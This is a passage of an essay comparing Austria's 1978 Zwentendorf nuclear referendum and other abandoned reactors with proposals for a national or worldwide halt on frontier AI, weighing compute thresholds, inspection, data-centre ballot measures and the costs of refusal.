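The Shoreham nuclear plant, on Long Island near New York City, cost about $6 billion, several times as much as Zwentendorf. After Three Mile Island, the surrounding county concluded that it could not evacuate residents safely, and the governor refused to approve an evacuation plan. The plant ran only in low-power tests. Its owner agreed to sell it to the state for one dollar, and electricity customers on Long Island spent decades paying off the debt.

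Kalkar, on the lower Rhine, was a fast breeder, a reactor designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it uses. It cost about seven billion marks. The state government turned against it and held back the final permits until the federal government and the companies gave up. The site is now an amusement park. Ferdinand Marcos, the dictator of the Philippines, had the Bataan plant built for more than $2 billion. Corazon Aquino's government shelved it in 1986, after Marcos fell and Chernobyl exploded, and Filipinos kept repaying the loans until 2007. Later governments have repeatedly considered starting it up.

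Austria wrote off the least money of the four cases. The other three strengthen the first premise, because they show that finished reactors were abandoned under very different political systems despite the money already spent. In 1987 Meadows doubted that the Austrian story could apply to Shoreham. She pointed out that Americans did not decide such questions by referendum, and that the United States had a nuclear industry and a nuclear-armed military with powerful lobbies. Two years later, the state and the owner still agreed to close Shoreham.

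Austria's case is unusual for other reasons. It decided before Three Mile Island, while the other three plants were all abandoned after Chernobyl. Its voters decided in what PLAGE calls the world's first binding national referendum on nuclear energy. Most importantly, Austria went on to ban the technology, whereas the United States abandoned one plant but kept about a hundred others running, and West Germany gave up its fast breeder but kept its ordinary reactors.

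A government that blocked one data centre, or stopped one company from releasing one model, would be doing roughly what New York did at Shoreham. A national ban on building frontier AI would be closer to the Atomsperrgesetz. Austria could ban nuclear power fairly easily because Zwentendorf was its only nuclear power plant, so abandoning the plant was almost the same as abandoning the technology. Even so, Austria gave up nuclear power only within its own borders. None of the four cases is a precedent for the worldwide halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want.

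### A binding vote and "strong public buy-in"

Austria's vote is also relevant to the question of who should decide whether to develop a technology. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at essentially all mental tasks. They want it to remain in place until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in".

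The Austrian ballot put a similar burden on the plant's supporters, who needed voters to approve a law permitting the start-up. The standard was much lower, however. A majority of one valid vote would have been enough, and Austria's scientists, who plainly disagreed, did not have to reach a consensus. If the yes side had narrowly won, Zwentendorf would have been permitted with the support of about 31 percent of the electorate, which few people would call strong buy-in.

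On the other hand, the Austrian rules produced a decision. The electorate, the question and the date were all fixed in advance, and everyone knew what would count as winning. The 2025 statement does not specify who would measure public support, how much would be enough or whether it would have to last. This matters because an Austrian government that relied on polls could have found public backing for the reactor in June 1978 or in 1985, and for scrapping it in 1987.

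A referendum would settle the matter only for the country that held it. Superintelligence could affect people everywhere, and no electorate includes them all.

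## Where the comparison with AI is disputed

Someone can accept the whole Austrian record and still doubt that it is relevant to AI. The doubts concern how far the effects of one country's refusal extend, how much there is to gain from AI, whether inspectors could detect cheating, when a refusal would have to come, and whether refusing would be wise.

### How far one country's refusal reaches

Austria's refusal did not stop nuclear power elsewhere, and Austria was still exposed to the risk, as when fallout from Chernobyl reached it in 1986. But by keeping Zwentendorf from opening, its voters ruled out an accident at a plant a short drive from Vienna.

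A national ban on AI might achieve less than Austria's vote against nuclear power did. In *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023), Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts draws lessons for AI from the group's case studies. Korzekwa points out that the risks of most earlier technologies grew with the number of installations. Someone worried about nuclear waste, for example, will think two power plants about twice as bad as one. If a single AI system could endanger the whole world, limiting AI only as effectively as nuclear power has been limited would be inadequate.

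The best reply is that Austria was a small customer of an industry based elsewhere, whereas a few countries dominate frontier AI. Most AI chips are in American data centres, and a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced ones. Unlike the Atomsperrgesetz, an American law would therefore apply where much of the technology is developed.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China also stopped but the two countries did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. Scher and colleagues therefore propose a worldwide halt led by the two countries, though they concede that the political will for it does not exist. On these estimates,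 one country's law could delay frontier AI but not stop it. The figures are hard to check because no leading country has yet stopped, so there is no example of how fast the others would catch up or whether they would slow down too.

American voters have begun to reject the data centres that run AI. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports at least 50 local ballot measures on data centres in 13 states during 2026. Voters chose tighter controls in 46 of the 47 decided by 4 November. Ohio had 21 measures on the November ballot. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that some Ohio towns, including Granville and Piqua, banned data centres outright. Others, such as Defiance, banned only those using more than 25 megawatts.

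A local vote can keep a new project out of a town, but it is less certain to stop one that already has its permits. In Trenton, Ohio, about 80 percent of voters approved a 25-megawatt limit while the developer Prologis was building a 250-megawatt data centre. *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026) reports that Prologis sued the city nine days later, arguing that it held valid permits and had already spent more than $42 million. In Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, planners approved a data centre under the old zoning rules because the developers had applied before the city tightened them. Austria had a similar problem in 1978, when Kreisky feared a lawsuit from the plant's owners. Unlike Trenton, which has to win in court, Austria could solve the problem by passing a national law.

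Developers can also go elsewhere. In May 2026, the planning commission of Boulder City, Nevada, voted 6 to 1 against advancing a data centre project on city land. In June, the federal Bureau of Land Management approved the project on public land nearby. The city appealed, and construction was on hold in October, according to Nevada News and Views' *Boulder City Said No. The Feds Approved It Anyway* (2026). In early December, KGTV's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* (2026) described continuing legal scrutiny after a ruling by an appeals board. West Virginia has exempted certified data centres from local rules altogether, as Kump's *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?* (2026) explains.

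State governments can block far more. Kump cites an estimate by the market research firm Cleanview that about 40 percent of planned American data centre capacity is in states whose newly elected governors have promised to stop or pause construction. The pause promised in Texas could affect up to 88.4 gigawatts, more than 120 times Zwentendorf's capacity. But a company can still train a model in another state or abroad.

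The local American measures were not really votes on AI, since residents mostly worried about water, electricity, noise and land. But Austria's national antinuclear movement also grew out of local fights, at Rüthi and St. Pantaleon, so the American measures may matter more for bringing campaigners together than for blocking buildings.

### Who gains from the technology

Refusing nuclear power was fairly easy for Austria. It had rivers for hydropower, it could burn coal or import electricity, and as a neutral country it had no military rival that would gain from Zwentendorf standing idle. AI, by contrast, could bring companies enormous profits and governments a military advantage.

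A 2023 review of whether AI could cause explosive economic growth predicted that restrictions on AI would be more like nuclear arms control, which has been only partly effective, than like the regulation of nuclear energy. The closest historical parallel it gave was England's ban on exporting Industrial Revolution machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers. People smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway from the 1780s to the 1840s, and the government eventually gave up. This is good evidence that valuable technologies spread, but weaker evidence about refusing a technology, because England was using the machines itself and only wanted to stop others from having them.

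Korzekwa argues that refusing a technology can cost society billions without costing any particular company or official very much. Much of the benefit of more nuclear plants, for example, would be better public health, which nobody can charge for. Korzekwa considers this the biggest reason to doubt that the group's cases show strong resistance to temptation, and expects the value of AI to be easier to capture.

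The doubt applies strongly to Austria. The loss on Zwentendorf fell on public bodies, and no founder or private shareholder lost a fortune. By contrast, Meta has committed more than $50 billion to a single data centre campus in Louisiana, according to Kump, and would have a strong reason to fight a law that made the campus worthless.

Supporters of a ban reply that the temptation depends on how dangerous people believe the technology is. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* argues that nobody can enjoy the benefits of a superintelligence that kills everyone. A government that believed this would see no advantage in building one first. But rival governments would both have to believe it, and each would have to trust that the other did.

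The comparison with nuclear weapons is also less discouraging than it seems, because only nine countries have them, far fewer than could build them. But countries with their own arsenals have almost never given them up, and the United States and China already have frontier AI.

The incentives seem to me the weakest part of the Austrian analogy.

Austria did not give up a military advantage when it rejected Zwentendorf, and the ban did not cost private companies a fortune. A state that gave up a militarily useful AI capability while its rival kept it would be much better evidence.

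### What inspectors can see

Nobody could have built and run Zwentendorf in secret. Construction took years on a single site, and activists found out about the secret fuel delivery. Korzekwa notes that a data centre training a new AI model may be hard to distinguish from one updating a search engine.

A finished model is harder still to control, because it is a set of computer files. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a cluster of a few can run it afterwards. For the leading openly available models, the weights, which are the numbers produced by training that determine how a model behaves, take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive.

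Proposals for a halt therefore concentrate on training, which needs the most hardware. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total, require approval and monitoring for those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. They would also require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility.

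A rough calculation shows how these limits fit together. If each chip performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the largest unmonitored cluster would need

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 5 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about four years, to reach the banned scale. A cheat in a hurry would have to hide a much larger cluster or link many small ones.

Better algorithms would gradually undermine the limits, whereas reactors never became easier to hide at a comparable rate. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Training an equally capable model below the monitoring threshold would require a 400-fold improvement, which would take about five and a half years at the slow rate or a year and a half at the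 fast rate.

Both papers therefore also propose restricting some AI research, which is harder to police than buildings. Inspectors could interview researchers, but a government might refuse access to its secret programmes. Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. States that did not trust the monitoring equipment could switch off their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, but they would lose the services those chips provided.

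Barnett and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, wrote the draft agreement. They want a halt to be possible, so their admissions about its difficulties deserve particular weight. Part of this dispute is about engineering. Equipment that could reliably distinguish training from ordinary use, even when a government was trying to disguise the training, would greatly strengthen the case for a ban, but Barnett says it still has to advance beyond prototypes.

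### Which stage of AI corresponds to start-up

Zwentendorf stood idle for more than six years while politicians argued about it. The delay cost money but created no radioactive waste. A company, by contrast, can use an AI model internally as soon as it is trained, months before the public hears of it. By the time voters were asked about its release, the model might already have helped build its successor.

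Starting a reactor corresponds to releasing an AI model publicly if the comparison is based on when customers get the product, but to an earlier step if it is based on when the danger begins. Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes one that could substantially help to develop a directly harmful system, which it could do before anyone outside the developer used it. Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because training normally leaves copies on many chips and nobody knows how to prove to another country that every copy is gone.

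The closest match to Zwentendorf in November 1978 is a finished data centre, with its chips installed, just before a large training run begins. But cancelling that run would mean refusing to develop a technology, while Austrians refused to deploy one that other countries had already developed.

Restricting deployment can slow development too. Korzekwa writes that nuclear plants became cheaper as more of them were built until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition reduced construction, leaving engineers fewer chances to learn. Korzekwa is very unsure whether this would also happen with AI, because companies may be able to develop dangerous systems with little deployment. A ban on releasing models could therefore leave the most dangerous work largely unaffected.

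Refusing new AI models before they are trained would waste less of the investment than Austria's rejection of Zwentendorf did. The plant's reactor had no other use, but a data centre barred from training new models could still run existing ones, which the draft agreement would allow. Investors who had paid for better models would still lose money.

Engineers also knew what Zwentendorf would do once it started, whereas nobody knows exactly what a new AI model will be able to do before it is trained. Limits on computing power address this uncertainty by requiring permission before the result is known, much as section 1 of the rejected Austrian bill would have required permission by law for every nuclear plant. The limits are a crude substitute for measuring danger, since they would stop some harmless models and might miss a dangerous one that needed unusually little computing power to train.

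The comparison depends heavily on how far existing models can already speed up AI research. Barnett's plan assumes that they are safe enough to keep running. If they are not, the equivalent of starting up the plant has already happened, and governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training, which Barnett thinks may be prohibitively difficult.

### Whether refusing is wise

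A country may be wrong to refuse a technology even if it is able to. Austria wrote off billions of schillings and probably suffered some extra deaths from coal pollution, while West Germany ran similar reactors for decades without a major accident. Anyone who thinks the vote was a mistake may wonder why it should encourage people to stop AI.

Several writers who use nuclear power as a precedent think that societies have handled it badly. Korzekwa calls public support for the current nuclear safety regime "gravely mistaken". Yudkowsky and Soares, who also think nuclear power is overregulated, suggest building more plants to make up for any progress lost by halting AI. They cite the case only to show that refusing a technology is feasible, which is fair, since even a mistaken refusal shows that.

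The vote raises the question of whether the same political pressures would stop the right technologies, since they can stop a safe one as easily as a dangerous one. Korzekwa observes that regulators get blamed when they approve something that goes wrong, but get little credit when it goes well, and nobody holds them to account for blocking something useful. Chernobyl was a strong argument for designing reactors responsibly, yet much of the public took it as a reason to abolish nuclear power. In Austria, a quarrel between two parties probably helped decide the vote.

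Scher and colleagues accept that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies. They make an exception for superintelligence because they think it could cause human extinction, a risk they say many experts put at around 10 percent. They also acknowledge that their agreement would mean giving up beneficial AI and the United States' lead, and could help authoritarian governments. Yudkowsky and Soares would limit the losses by keeping today's chatbots and exempting medical AI, with adequate oversight.

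The stakes with AI are much higher than they were for Austria in 1978. Austria gave up about a tenth of its electricity, which it could replace. A mistaken ban on advanced AI could delay cures for serious diseases, while a mistaken decision to go ahead could be impossible to undo if the warnings are right. Judging which mistake is worse mainly requires evidence about how dangerous AI is, which the Zwentendorf vote cannot provide.

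The Austrian record is more useful for judging how long a ban might last. Austria's ban began as a truce between parties and is now in the constitution. People who want AI stopped only until it is safe would need to decide in advance who could lift the ban, and on what evidence.
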